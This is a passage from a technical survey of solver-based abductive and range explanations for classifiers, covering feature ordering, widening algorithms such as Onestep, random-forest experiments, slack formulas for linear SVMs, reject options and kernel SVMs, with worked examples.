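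The order can make a large difference to the size of an explanation. De Palma and colleagues compared four orders on pictures of traffic signs, using a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with the order from an earlier tool, VeriX, and between 352 and 357 with the three newer orders. The newer orders all rank pixels by a bound on how much freeing each one alone could harm the prediction, starting with the least harmful. None of the newer orders was best in every test. On MNIST, with layers of 50 neurons, one of the two orders that De Palma and colleagues proposed gave explanations of 102 pixels, against 77 for the order from VeriX+, the successor to VeriX.

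Boumazouza and colleagues object that this approach is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method begins without an order. It computes a limit on how much each feature could contribute to a change of class, then frees a large group of features whose combined limits are too small to change the class. Because the limits can overestimate the contributions, this step may keep features that an exact solver would free.

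For some classifiers, the right order can be calculated. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the outputs, so the amount by which one feature can lower the score does not depend on the others. Fixing the features that can lower it most, until the class is certain, gives a smallest explanation. (The same idea works for linear classifiers, in polynomial time.) Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, compared the average size of these explanations with the results of the deletion algorithm, again letting free features vary only within a limited distance:

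| Dataset | Smallest | Deletion, ordered by sensitivity | Deletion, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.00 | 16.27 | 16.58 |
| Credit | 3.76 | 3.82 | 12.42 |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.59 | 9.45 | 15.60 |

Ordering features by sensitivity produced explanations very close to the smallest size on the credit data but made almost no difference on the breast cancer data. The gaps between subset-minimal and smallest explanations are much wider than in the 2018 experiments, so the finding that these gaps are slight does not hold for every classifier. Finding the smallest explanations was faster than deletion on the first two datasets but slower on the third.

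The advantage shrinks when the model also has terms for pairs of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the method to such models by requiring a stricter condition than ordinary sufficiency. Its explanations are the smallest that meet this condition, but they were shorter on average than those found by deletion on fewer than half of nine datasets.

### Length and the reader

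Researchers look for short explanations on the assumption that people find them better. Ignatiev and colleagues write that small explanations are generally accepted as easier to understand, and Bassan and colleagues cite a consensus that smaller sets tend to be more informative. If one sufficient set contains another, the smaller set gives a rule that covers every input the larger one covers, and more. This is a reason to remove unnecessary features, but not to prefer a smallest explanation to a longer subset-minimal one, since each may cover inputs that the other misses, as {f1} and {f2, f3} do in the earlier example.

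Some evidence suggests that solver-based explanations pick out sensible features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* used traffic-sign pictures with the sign's position already marked. About 93% of the features in its explanations lay within the marked area, compared with 60% for Anchors. This comparison only measures where the features are, so it doesn't show whether a shorter list helps anyone understand the decision.

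Other results suggest that an explanation's length is a poor guide to its clarity. When Ignatiev and colleagues freed the pixels of a digit image in order from top left to bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. It was correct and subset-minimal, but they admitted that it gave no reasonable hint of why the network had recognised the digit. They considered the explanation better when they started by freeing the pixels far from the centre.

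Bassan and Katz grouped neighbouring pixels into "bundles" that the algorithm had to fix or free together. After looking at the images, they judged the resulting explanations less complex and easier to understand, even though these contained more pixels. Neither they nor Ignatiev and colleagues tested their explanations on users.

Freeing more features can also lower the guaranteed confidence, as the running example showed. A reader may also prefer two familiar measurements to one obscure one. Ignatiev and colleagues note that their approach could account for such preferences by weighting features differently. If f1 had a weight of 3 and the other features a weight of 1, the search would return {f2, f3} instead of {f1}.

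## From fixed values to maximal ranges

A subset-minimal set identifies which features determine a decision, but its rule fixes each one at a single value. In the running example, with the score 2·f1 + f2 − f3 − 1 and the instance (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), the set {f1, f2} gives the rule "f1 is 0.9 and f2 is 0.8, therefore +". A range explanation keeps the same features but replaces their values with ranges, which are widened until any further widening would include an input of another class.

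### The definition

Izza and colleagues start from an abductive explanation and give each of its features i a set Eᵢ of allowed values. The result is a range explanation if it meets three conditions:

1. Each Eᵢ contains vᵢ, the instance's own value.
2. For every x in the domain, if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for each feature i in the explanation, then κ(x) = κ(v).
3. If we add any other values from the domain to one of the sets and leave the rest alone, condition 2 fails.

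Condition 2 is sufficiency, and condition 3 makes the ranges maximal. Condition 3 only rules out widening one feature's range at a time. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) instead requires that no larger box containing the rule's box be sufficient. The two definitions are equivalent because any larger sufficient box would contain a box that widens the rule's box in just one feature, and that box would also be sufficient.

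A maximal rule can be small, and an instance can have many maximal rules. In the running example, "f1 is at least 0.6 and f2 is at least 0.8" and "f1 is at least 0.9 and f2 is at least 0.2" are both maximal, and each covers inputs that the other does not.

For numerical features, the algorithms below search only for an unbroken interval around the instance's value, so the result can fall short of condition 3. Suppose a classifier outputs + unless f1 lies between 0.4 and 0.5. For an instance with f1 at 0.8, the widest safe interval runs from just above 0.5 to 1, but the definition would also include the values below 0.4, which are safe too. Safe values can be split this way in neural networks and tree models, but not in a linear SVM, because its score only rises or only falls as a feature increases. For neural networks and tree models, "maximal" therefore means in practice that neither end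 of an interval can move outward.

### Why every feature stays necessary

The counterexamples that show each feature is necessary remain valid after the ranges are widened, so no range can grow to cover its feature's whole domain. If the range for f2 did, the rule would no longer restrict f2, and the ranges for the other features would be sufficient without it. Since the instance's values lie inside those ranges, fixing the other features at those values would also be sufficient, so the original set containing f2 would not be subset-minimal.

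A numerical range can therefore reach one end of its domain but not both, as with glucose and BMI in the diabetes rule. A yes/no feature cannot be widened, because adding its other value would cover the whole domain.

All this depends on choosing the features before widening anything. Izza and colleagues mention an alternative that starts with every feature fixed, widens each in turn and drops those whose ranges cover the whole domain. They write that the remaining features form an abductive explanation, but the running example shows that they may not. With f2 at 0.8 and f3 at 0.2, the range for f1 can extend down to 0.2. This uses up all the slack (the amount by which the score can still fall before the class changes), so f2 cannot go below 0.8 and f3 cannot go above 0.2. The rule becomes

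f1 ≥ 0.2, f2 ≥ 0.8 and f3 ≤ 0.2, therefore +

None of these ranges covers a whole domain, so all three features remain, even though fixing f1 and f2 alone is sufficient. Izza and colleagues prefer to start from an abductive explanation because it is faster. The example shows a second reason to do so, since only this order guarantees a subset-minimal feature set.

### Widening in steps

Izza and colleagues propose an algorithm that widens the range of one feature at a time. For each end of a range, it first uses the solver to check whether the range can extend to the end of the domain. If not, it moves the end outward in small steps of δ, testing after each step whether the rule is still sufficient, and undoes the first step that fails. Features already widened keep their new ranges, and the rest stay fixed at the instance's values.

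Their example is a classifier that grades students. It takes four marks from 0 to 10, for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R), and computes the score

S = max(0.3·Q + 0.6·X + 0.1·H, R)

The grade is A if S is at least 9, B if it is at least 7 but below 9, and C or lower otherwise. One student scores 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on homework and 8 on the project. The weighted sum is 1.5 + 6 + 0.5 = 8, which equals the project mark, so S is 8 and the grade is B.

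The deletion algorithm tries the features in the order Q, X, H, R. It keeps Q, because a quiz mark of 10 would raise the weighted sum to 9.5 and the grade to A. It then frees X and H, because with Q at 5 the weighted sum cannot exceed 8.5, and the project mark keeps S from falling below 8. It keeps R, because a project mark of 10 would give an A. The rule with fixed values is "Q is 5 and R is 8, therefore B".

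With δ = 0.2, the algorithm starts with the upper end of Q's range. The exam and homework marks are free, so the highest possible weighted sum is 0.3·Q + 6 + 1. At Q = 10 this is 10, so the range cannot extend to the end of the domain. The algorithm then tries 5.2, 5.4 and so on. At 6.6 the highest possible sum is 8.98, which is still a B, but at 6.8 it is 9.04, which is an A, so the upper end goes back to 6.6. The lower end needs only one test, because R = 8 guarantees at least a B even if Q is 0.

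The algorithm then turns to R, with Q anywhere from 0 to 6.6. The project mark can rise to 8.8, but at 9.0 the grade becomes A. In the other direction, the worst case is a student with 0 in everything else, whose score is just R. The range can therefore extend down to 7.0 but not to 6.8. The finished rule is

if Q is between 0 and 6.6 and R is between 7 and 8.8, the grade is B

The exact limits are Q below 20/3 (about 6.67) and R below 9. The lower limit of 7 for R is exact only because 7 happens to be a whole number of steps from 8. The widening takes 24 tests, 11 for Q and 13 for R.

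A larger δ needs fewer tests but can lose much more of the range. If δ were 2, the first step for Q would go to 7 and fail, leaving the upper end at 5. However, a large δ cannot make the rule wrong. Each test covers every value in the wider range, not just its new end, so the algorithm cannot step over a counterexample.

Izza and colleagues suggest taking large steps first, then small ones. In the grade example, steps of 0.5 raise the upper end of Q to 6.5 in three successful tests, and the test at 7 fails. Steps of 0.01 from 6.5 then reach 6.66, and the test at 6.67 fails. This takes 21 tests, compared with 167 for steps of 0.01 throughout.

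They also suggest binary search, which tests the midpoint between the highest limit known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe. For Q, these start at 5 and 10. 7.5 fails, 6.25 passes, 6.875 fails, 6.5625 passes and 6.71875 fails, so five tests place the limit between 6.5625 and 6.71875. The method works because a counterexample to one upper limit is also a counterexample to any higher one, so a rule that is sufficient with one limit is sufficient with any lower one. If the domain has no upper end, the algorithm can first double its steps until a test fails, then search between the last two values.

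### Categories and split points

The values of some features have no order, so they cannot form an interval. For these features, the algorithm tries adding each other value in turn and keeps those that leave the rule sufficient.

In an example from Izza and colleagues, a classifier predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and the color of the car. It predicts a risk for young adults and seniors whose car is red, blue, green or black, and no risk for adults or for anyone with a silver or white car. For a young adult with a red car, the abductive explanation needs both features. The algorithm then tests the other values of each feature. It rejects "adult" and adds "senior", then adds blue, green and black and rejects silver and white. After these seven tests, the rule is that the classifier predicts a risk for any young adult or senior with a red, blue, green or black car. This needs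 no δ and no approximation, because the algorithm tests each value separately.

Tree models allow the same treatment of numerical features. A decision tree only compares a feature with thresholds, called split points, so it treats all values between two neighbouring split points alike. The algorithm can therefore handle each interval as a single value, which makes the search finite and exact.

Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest of three trees for the Iris data. The trees compare petal width with 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65, which divide a domain of 0 to 3 into four intervals. Two of the three trees vote for "setosa" whenever the petal width is at most 0.75, whatever the other measurements are. For a flower with a petal width of 0.2, the abductive explanation is therefore "petal width is 0.2", which can be widened to "petal width is at most 0.75". Adding the next interval would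 make the explanation incorrect, because all three trees vote for "versicolor" on an otherwise identical flower with a petal width of 0.8.

Real forests have many more split points. With 100 trees, a feature can have hundreds of intervals, and the number of tests grows accordingly.

### The random-forest experiment

Izza and colleagues tested the algorithm on 38 datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 18 classes. For each dataset they trained a random forest of 100 trees, each between 3 and 10 questions deep, and explained up to 200 randomly chosen instances. A SAT solver, which handles constraints over true/false variables, carried out the algorithm's tests without a time limit on a laptop with a dual-core processor.

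A range explanation took 7.11 seconds on average across the datasets. On half of them, the average was under half a second. The slowest dataset, wpbc, which contains records of breast cancer patients, averaged 144.48 seconds per explanation. Without it, the overall average falls to about 3.4 seconds. The table gives averages for seven of the datasets. "Intervals added" is the average number of values or intervals that widening added.

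| Dataset | Features | Features in the explanation | Intervals added | Seconds, fixed values | Seconds, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 2.2 | 20.7 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| adult | 12 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| ring | 20 | 9.6 | 720.5 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| magic | 10 | 6.3 | 831.7 | 0.25 | 6.84 |
| karhunen | 64 | 34.8 | 392.4 | 3.07 | 17.14 |
| vowel | 13 | 7.7 | 401.5 | 1.28 | 28.05 |
| wpbc | 33 | 19.9 | 211.2 | 0.80 | 144.48 |

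Explanations with fixed values took an average of 0.41 seconds to compute over the 38 datasets, and explanations with ranges took about 17 times as long. On wpbc, ranges took 180 times as long. Izza and colleagues say that ranges do not take that much longer than fixed values, which fits the adult and iris data but not these figures. Most users could still wait a few seconds for an explanation, so the method was practical for these forests, except the one for wpbc.

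The number of intervals is a poor predictor of computation time. The ranges for the ring data covered more than three times as many intervals as those for wpbc but took less than 1% of the time to compute. One likely reason is that a single test can extend a range to the end of the domain, adding all the remaining intervals at once. Another is that some tests are much harder for the solver than others.

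The algorithm could not widen anything on three datasets, as expected from the argument about whole domains, because their features are all yes/no. Widening succeeded on the other 35. The 2024 version of the study by Izza and colleagues, which uses 35 datasets and has an average time of 7.72 seconds and the same maximum, reports how much more the wider rules cover. If each interval between split points counts as one value, the ranges for the iris dataset cover about 900 times as many combinations of values as the fixed rule, and those for the texture dataset cover about 5 × 10³⁸ times as many.

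Such figures are huge because the gains multiply from feature to feature, and they do not mean that the rules cover most inputs. In 2025, Izza and colleagues measured coverage as a share of the domain's volume. For ordinary range explanations of random forests, average coverage ranged from 0.39% to 52.42% across twelve datasets and was below 10% on eight of them. For a wine dataset, the gain was about 20 million times in the 2024 study, while coverage was 1.51% in the 2025 study. The two studies used different forests, but the contrast shows how little a rule with fixed values covers.

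### Finding each end by optimisation

Linear SVMs and ReLU networks have no split points, so a stepwise search on them needs a δ. Rocha Filho and colleagues avoid this with Onestep, which asks the solver for the nearest value at which the class can change. To find the upper end of the range for feature i, it solves this problem:

minimise xᵢ, subject to

- vᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ
- lₕ ≤ xₕ ≤ uₕ for each feature h that already has a range
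- xⱼ = vⱼ for each feature j still waiting for one
- L₉ ≤ x₉ ≤ U₉ for each feature g outside the explanation, writing 9 for g
- κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

L and U are the lower and upper ends of a feature's domain, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of its range. The problem for the lower end is symmetric. It maximises xᵢ subject to Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ vᵢ and the same remaining constraints.

The problem is an LP for a linear SVM (where a formula can replace the solver altogether) and a MILP for a ReLU network.

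If the problem is infeasible, no value on that side of vᵢ can change the class, and the range extends to the end of the domain. Otherwise the solver returns a value t, and the range ends short of t by the safety margin ε. In the running example, with ε = 0.001 and f1 first, Onestep solves four problems:

| Problem | Other features | Nearest value where the class can change | End of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
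| f1, upward from 0.9 | f2 at 0.8, f3 free | none | 1 |
| f1, downward from 0.9 | f2 at 0.8, f3 free | 0.6 | 0.601 |
| f2, upward from 0.8 | f1 from 0.601 to 1, f3 free | none | 1 |
| f2, downward from 0.8 | f1 from 0.601 to 1, f3 free | 0.798 | 0.799 |

Under the rule that f1 is at least 0.601 and f2 is at least 0.799, the lowest possible score is 1.202 + 0.799 − 1 − 1 = 0.001.

If Onestep widens f2 first, the range for f2 extends down to 0.201. The class can then change once f1 falls to 0.8995. Adding ε gives 0.9005, which would exclude the instance, so the range for f1 starts at 0.9 instead.

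The value t is the exact limit because the solver finds a counterexample with xᵢ = t and proves that none exists with xᵢ between vᵢ and t. Any range that reaches t is therefore wrong, and any range that stops before t is safe. The minimum is over all the features at once, so the proof covers every combination of values that the rule allows for the other features.

Onestep can solve for the two ends of a range separately because every counterexample has a single value of xᵢ, which lies either above or below vᵢ. If neither half of the range contains a counterexample, the whole range contains none. The upper end therefore doesn't depend on the lower end, and a program could solve for both at the same time.

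Two different features are not independent in this way, just as they are not in the deletion algorithm. Lowering f1 to 0.6 or f2 to 0.2 is safe on its own, but an input with both changes and f3 at 1 scores −0.6. Onestep must therefore account for the ranges it has already found.

Processing the features in sequence also guarantees that the finished rule is sufficient, because the abductive explanation is sufficient at the start and remains sufficient after each new range is added.

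The ranges are maximal up to ε for a reason similar to why one pass of the deletion algorithm is enough. When Onestep sets the upper end of the range for feature i, the solver has a counterexample at xᵢ = t. In that counterexample, the features that already have ranges lie within them, and the features not yet processed are at the instance's values. The ranges those features get later always include the instance's values, so the counterexample satisfies every other condition of the finished rule. If the range for feature i extended to t, the rule would cover the counterexample. Since the range ends no more than ε short of t, no end can move outward by ε or more while the others stay where they are, and a second pass over the features would gain almost nothing.

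The proof assumes that the solver finds the true minimum, and stopping early is riskier here than in the stepwise method. There, if a yes/no test runs out of time, the algorithm can treat it as a failure and keep the last safe range. An optimisation that stops early may have found a counterexample at 0.75 while a closer one exists at 0.7, and a range ending just short of 0.75 would wrongly include 0.7. MILP solvers also keep a proven lower bound on the true minimum. Ending the range at this bound minus ε keeps it correct but may make it narrower than necessary.

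### Fewer calls, harder calls

In the grade example, the number of solver calls needed to find the upper end of Q depends on the precision as follows. The counts for both searches include the first test at the end of the domain.

| Precision δ | Calls, steps of δ | Upper end found | Calls, binary search | Upper end found | Calls, optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 6.6 | 6 | 6.563 | 1 |
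| 0.01 | 168 | 6.66 | 10 | 6.660 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,668 | 6.666 | 14 | 6.666 | 1 |

Making δ ten times smaller makes the stepwise search about ten times as long, while binary search needs only three or four more calls. Onestep always needs one call for each end of a feature's range, so two per feature.

If an explanation has 20 features, each with the domain [0, 1], and both ends of every range move by 0.3, then with δ = 0.001 the stepwise search makes about 12,000 calls, binary search makes at most 440, and Onestep makes 40.

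However, one optimisation can take longer than one yes/no test. A test can stop at the first counterexample, at any distance from the instance. Izza and colleagues encode tree models so that the solver maximises another class's lead over the instance's class, but they note that it can stop at any lead, since that settles the question. An optimisation that looks for the closest counterexample has to continue until it has proved that none is closer.

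The same distinction appears in research on small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) distinguishes checking whether any change within a given limit alters the class from finding the size of the smallest change that does. The stepwise method solves many problems of the first kind, while Onestep solves one of the second kind, with distance measured along a single feature.

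For an LP, an optimisation is usually only modestly harder than a test. For a MILP it can be much harder, because the solver may have to rule out many more on/off patterns before it can prove that a value is the minimum. The stepwise and binary searches do not avoid all of this work. Their last tests fall close to the limit, where a counterexample barely exists or barely fails to exist, and these tests may be nearly as hard as the optimisation. Call counts alone are therefore not enough to determine which method is faster on a network.

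Rocha Filho and colleagues describe Onestep as more efficient than the stepwise method and use it as a reference point for that method in their experiments, but they timed only Onestep and Twostep. The times for random forests are not comparable, since they come from different classifiers, a different kind of solver and a different computer. The argument for Onestep's speed also compares it with small fixed steps, although Izza and colleagues had already proposed binary search, which needs about ten tests per end of a range instead of hundreds. Onestep's advantage over binary search is much less certain.

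Onestep is also an imperfect substitute for the stepwise method when comparing coverage. Rocha Filho and colleagues reason that because Twostep covers more inputs than Onestep, it also covers more than the stepwise method. This holds if δ is very small, since Onestep and the stepwise method then find nearly the same ranges. But in the running example, steps of 0.2 lower f1 to 0.7, where the next step fails, and then lower f2 to 0.6. The resulting rule covers 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the domain, while Onestep's rule covers 0.399 × 0.201, or about 8%. The coarse steps stopped f1 early, which left more slack for f2. Twostep is designed to produce this effect.

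## Support vector machines

For a linear SVM, the condition that the class changes is a single linear inequality, so the optimisation problems in Onestep are LPs. In the running example, the score is 2·f1 + f2 − f3 − 1 and the instance is (0.9, 0.8, 0.2). With {f1, f2} as the explanation, the LP for the lower end of the range for f1 is

maximise f1, subject to 0 ≤ f1 ≤ 0.9, f2 = 0.8, 0 ≤ f3 ≤ 1 and 2·f1 + f2 − f3 − 1 ≤ 0

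The solution is f1 = 0.6, with f3 at 1. The LPs for the other ends have the same form.

Rocha Filho and colleagues solved such LPs with the solver CPLEX, which took at most about 0.15 seconds per rule on average. But these LPs are simple enough to solve with a formula instead.

### The slack formula

A linear score is a sum with a separate term for each feature, so we can find the lowest score that a rule allows by minimising each term separately. For an instance of class +, the worst case puts each feature with a positive weight at the lower end of its range and each feature with a negative weight at the upper end. For an instance of class −, these ends are swapped.

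Suppose that the instance belongs to class +, the features in the explanation are fixed at the instance's values, and the free features sit at their most harmful ends. The score is then the slack:

S = b + (the sum of wᵢ·vᵢ over the fixed features) + (the sum of min(wⱼ·Lⱼ, wⱼ·Uⱼ) over the free features)

The explanation is sufficient exactly when S is at least 0. For {f1, f2}, S = −1 + 1.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

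If feature i now moves a distance d in its harmful direction, its term falls by |wᵢ|·d and the other terms stay the same. The class cannot change as long as |wᵢ|·d is at most S. The range for feature i can therefore extend a distance of

S / |wᵢ|

in the harmful direction, or to the end of the domain if that is nearer. In the other direction the score only rises, so the range always extends to the end of the domain. When several features move, their effects add up, so a rule that lets each feature i move a distance dᵢ in its harmful direction is sufficient exactly when the sum of |wᵢ|·dᵢ is at most S.

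For an instance of class −, S is the distance from the highest possible score up to 0. A score of exactly 0 belongs to class +, so the features must use less than S, and their ranges end just short of the limit.

The running example has two explanations, {f1, f2} and {f1, f3}, and both leave a slack of 0.6. Widening f1 first lowers it by 0.6/2 = 0.3. Widening f2 first lowers it by 0.6/1 = 0.6. The weight of f3 is −1, so its harmful direction is upward, and widening it first raises it by 0.6. These are the four resulting rules:

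| Explanation | Widened first | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| {f1, f2} | f1 | f1 in [0.6, 1] and f2 in [0.8, 1] |
| {f1, f2} | f2 | f1 in [0.9, 1] and f2 in [0.2, 1] |
| {f1, f3} | f1 | f1 in [0.6, 1] and f3 in [0, 0.2] |
| {f1, f3} | f3 | f1 in [0.9, 1] and f3 in [0, 0.8] |

In each rule, the feature widened first uses all the slack. The other feature can then move only in the direction that cannot change the prediction, so one end of its range stays at the instance's value.

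This always happens when the feature set is subset-minimal, because no range can then cover its whole domain. The slack therefore runs out before any range reaches the harmful end of its domain. In an explanation with ten features, widening the first one uses all the slack, and the other nine ranges each have the instance's value as one end.

Such rules can exclude inputs that belong to the class more clearly than the instance does. For example, the input (0.95, 0.79, 0) scores 1.69, higher than the instance's 1.4, but the first rule in the table excludes it because 0.79 is just below 0.8. Twostep reduces this problem by widening every range partway before widening any range fully.

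The formula works only if each feature can vary independently of the others. If f3 can never exceed f2, for example, the formula may still combine f2 = 0 with f3 = 1 and so underestimate the slack. Linear constraints between features therefore make a solver necessary again, but the problem is still an LP.

### Explanations in polynomial time

The deletion algorithm solves one LP for each of the n features. Rocha Filho and colleagues point out that a subset-minimal explanation of a linear SVM can therefore be computed in polynomial time. Onestep solves two more LPs for each feature in the explanation, so computing the complete range rule also takes polynomial time.

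The slack formula reduces each deletion test to a subtraction. Freeing a feature can lower the score by at most |wᵢ| times the distance from the instance's value to the harmful end of the domain, an amount called the feature's drop. In the running example, the drops are 1.8 for f1, 0.8 for f2 and 0.8 for f3. With all features fixed, the slack is the instance's score, 1.4, and freeing f3 reduces it to 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6.

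Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, showed that fixing the features with the largest drops first, until the class is certain, gives a smallest explanation. Neural additive models use the same order. In the running example, the lowest score with every feature free is −2. Fixing f1 raises it by 1.8 to −0.2, and fixing f2 raises it by 0.8 to 0.6, so the method stops at {f1, f2}.

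No smaller set can work. If the method stops after k features, the k − 1 features with the largest drops were not enough, and any other k − 1 features raise the lowest score by the same amount or less. The running time is proportional to n·log n because of the sorting.

The task resembles the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items of different sizes and values. Knapsack is NP-hard in general, but this case is easier because only the number of features matters, so every feature has the same size. If we give features different sizes to reflect a reader's preferences, the task becomes the general knapsack problem, which is still manageable when the sizes are small whole numbers.

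The sorting method also works for range rules. The slack equals the lowest score with every feature free plus the sum of the fixed features' drops, so fixing the k features with the largest drops leaves the most slack for widening the ranges.

Marques-Silva and colleagues developed the method for naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per feature for each class and choose the class with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a naive Bayes classifier with two classes is linear. Their example predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from whether the listener likes each of four stations, and 10% of listeners are young. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4, the classifier predicts "young" with a score of 2.56.

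The drops for the four stations are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. The third is 0 because liking station 3 already counts against "young", so changing that answer could only raise the score. If all four answers can vary, the lowest possible score is −12.26. Fixing the answers for stations 1 and 2 raises it by 12.33, to 0.07, which is just enough to guarantee the classification. The explanation is that anyone who likes station 1 and dislikes station 2 is classified as young, whatever they think of the other two.

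The method avoids the exponential growth of the decision diagrams that Shih and colleagues used. Marques-Silva and colleagues also gave an algorithm that lists all the subset-minimal explanations of a decision. It goes through the sorted features and decides whether to fix each one, following a choice only if at least one explanation remains possible. The wait between explanations is therefore short, but the full list can be very long. If 30 features have equal drops and any 15 of them are enough, there are 155,117,520 explanations.

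The weights of a linear classifier don't always show which features determine a prediction. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the score −0.8·f1 + 2·f2 + 0.05 and the instance (0.0526, 0.3), where both features have the domain [0, 1]. The weight of f2 is larger, but f1 alone determines the class. Feature f2 can fall only from 0.3 to 0, which lowers the score by 0.6, while f1 can rise from 0.0526 to 1, which lowers it by about 0.76. With f1 fixed, the lowest possible score is about 0.008, and this slack allows the range rule "f1 is at most 0.0625, therefore +".

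### A reject option

A classifier with a reject option leaves inputs close to the boundary, which it would most often get wrong, to a person or another model. Rocha Filho and colleagues studied linear SVMs with two thresholds, a negative one, t−, and a positive one, t+. These give three outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition on the score | Condition for a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| + | above t+ | score ≤ t+ |
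| − | below t− | score ≥ t− |
| rejected | from t− to t+ | score > t+ or score < t− |

The thresholds were chosen after training, by trying 100 pairs and keeping the one with the lowest value of E + 0.24·R, where E is the error rate among the accepted training examples and R is the share of training examples rejected. On the diabetes data, accuracy on accepted test cases rose from 76.6% to 92.2%, but the classifier rejected about 60% of the cases. On a dataset of spinal measurements, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 89.7%, with 48% rejected.

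For an accepted instance, the counterexample condition is still one linear inequality, so each deletion test is one LP. The only change is that the score must stay beyond a threshold instead of 0. An explanation for class + therefore guarantees a minimum score, like the explanations of Chagas and colleagues with τ set to t+.

A rejected instance needs more work because its score could leave the band at either end. A counterexample is an input with a score above t+ or below t−. This "or" condition is not a linear constraint, but it can be checked with two LPs, one for each case. The explanation is sufficient if both LPs are infeasible, so the deletion algorithm needs at most 2n LPs and still runs in polynomial time.

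The study fixes features at single values and leaves ranges to future work, but the slack formula extends to them directly. A rejected instance has two slacks, one from the lowest possible score down to t− and one from the highest possible score up to t+. Suppose the running example has thresholds of −1.2 and 1.2. The instance (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0, so the classifier rejects it. With only f1 fixed, the score lies between −1 and 1, which leaves a slack of 0.2 on each side. Since f1 has a weight of 2, it can move by 0.1 either way, and the rule is

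if f1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, the input is rejected

The range here reaches neither end of its feature's domain, because moving the feature's value in either direction can change the prediction, whereas every range in a rule for an ordinary linear SVM reaches one end.

The team computed an explanation for every instance in six datasets, using the open-source LP solver CBC. The table gives averages for three of the datasets and the times for Anchors on the same rejected instances. The wine classifier rejected only one instance.

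| Dataset | Features | Size, class − | Size, rejected | Seconds, class − | Seconds, rejected | Seconds, Anchors, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 7.44 | 12.00 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.60 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 22.29 | 27.08 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 20.66 |
| Sonar | 60 | 50.39 | 56.16 | 0.86 | 1.27 | 257.51 |

Rejected instances needed more features, as expected when the score has to stay inside a band. Explaining them took less than twice as long, probably because the second LP is unnecessary whenever the first finds a counterexample. The speed gap was largest for sonar instances of class +, where Anchors took 286 times as long as the LPs.

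Anchors' rules were longer than the solver-based explanations for wines of class − (12.98 features on average, against 7.44) and shorter for wines of class + (2.80, against 7.04). Rocha Filho and colleagues attribute the cases where Anchors' rules are shorter to its lack of a correctness guarantee.

The sonar figures also show that a provably correct, subset-minimal explanation can barely simplify a decision, since it may still fix 56 of the 60 measurements.

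*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) proves that for accepted instances, fixing the features with the largest drops first still gives a smallest explanation. For a rejected instance, each feature has two drops, one towards each threshold. Fixing a feature may do a lot to prevent a low score but little to prevent a high one, so sorting by one of the drops can give a larger set than necessary.

### Polynomial and RBF kernels

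A flat boundary cannot separate the classes if, for example, one surrounds the other. A kernel SVM can draw curved boundaries. Its score compares the input x with some of the training examples, called support vectors:

score = a1·k(s1, x) + a2·k(s2, x) + … + aN·k(sN, x) + b

Here s1 to sN are the support vectors, a1 to aN are positive or negative weights found in training, and the kernel k is a function that compares two points. Three kernels are common:

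- linear: k(s, x) = s·x
- polynomial: k(s, x) = (s·x + c)ᵈ
- radial basis function (RBF): k(s, x) = e^(−γ‖s − x‖²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as x moves away from s

The slack formula applies only to the linear kernel, where the sum reduces to one weight per feature. With the other kernels, the condition for a counterexample is not linear, and neither an LP nor a MILP can express it exactly. For example, squaring s·x + c produces terms such as f1² and f1·f2, so the most harmful value of one feature can depend on the value of another. Algorithms that decide polynomial inequalities exactly take exponential time in the worst case.

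Even the search for the lowest score changes. For a linear SVM it is always at a corner of the rule's box. Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, describe an SVM with three support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree 2, whose score simplifies to

2·f1² + 2(2 + √2)·f2 + 1, or about 2·f1² + 6.83·f2 + 1

The boundary is a parabola. In the box where f1 runs from −1 to 1 and f2 from −0.293 to 0, the score is about 1 at the two lower corners and 3 at the two upper ones, so all four corners belong to class +. But the score is −1 at the middle of the lower edge, where f1 is 0, so a test of only the corners would accept a wrong rule.

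The safe values of a feature can also form separate intervals. With f2 fixed at −0.293, the class is + when f1 is above about 0.71 or below −0.71, but not in between.

### Proofs from bounds on the score

One can still prove that a rule is sufficient without finding the exact lowest score, by finding a lower bound on the score that is at least 0. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, compute such bounds for polynomial and RBF kernels to prove that small changes to an image leave its class unchanged. This is the same problem as testing a range rule, since both require checking whether the class is constant throughout a box.

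The simpler method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each feature by its range and carries the ranges through the formula. In one example, f1 lies between 4 and 6, f2 lies between 0 and 2, and one support vector is (10, −4). The product s·x then lies between 10·4 − 4·2 = 32 and 10·6 − 4·0 = 60, and its square lies between 1,024 and 3,600. After adding the terms for all four support vectors and the bias, the method finds that the score lies between −9.23 and 12.74. This interval includes scores for both classes, so it doesn't prove that the prediction stays the same across these ranges.

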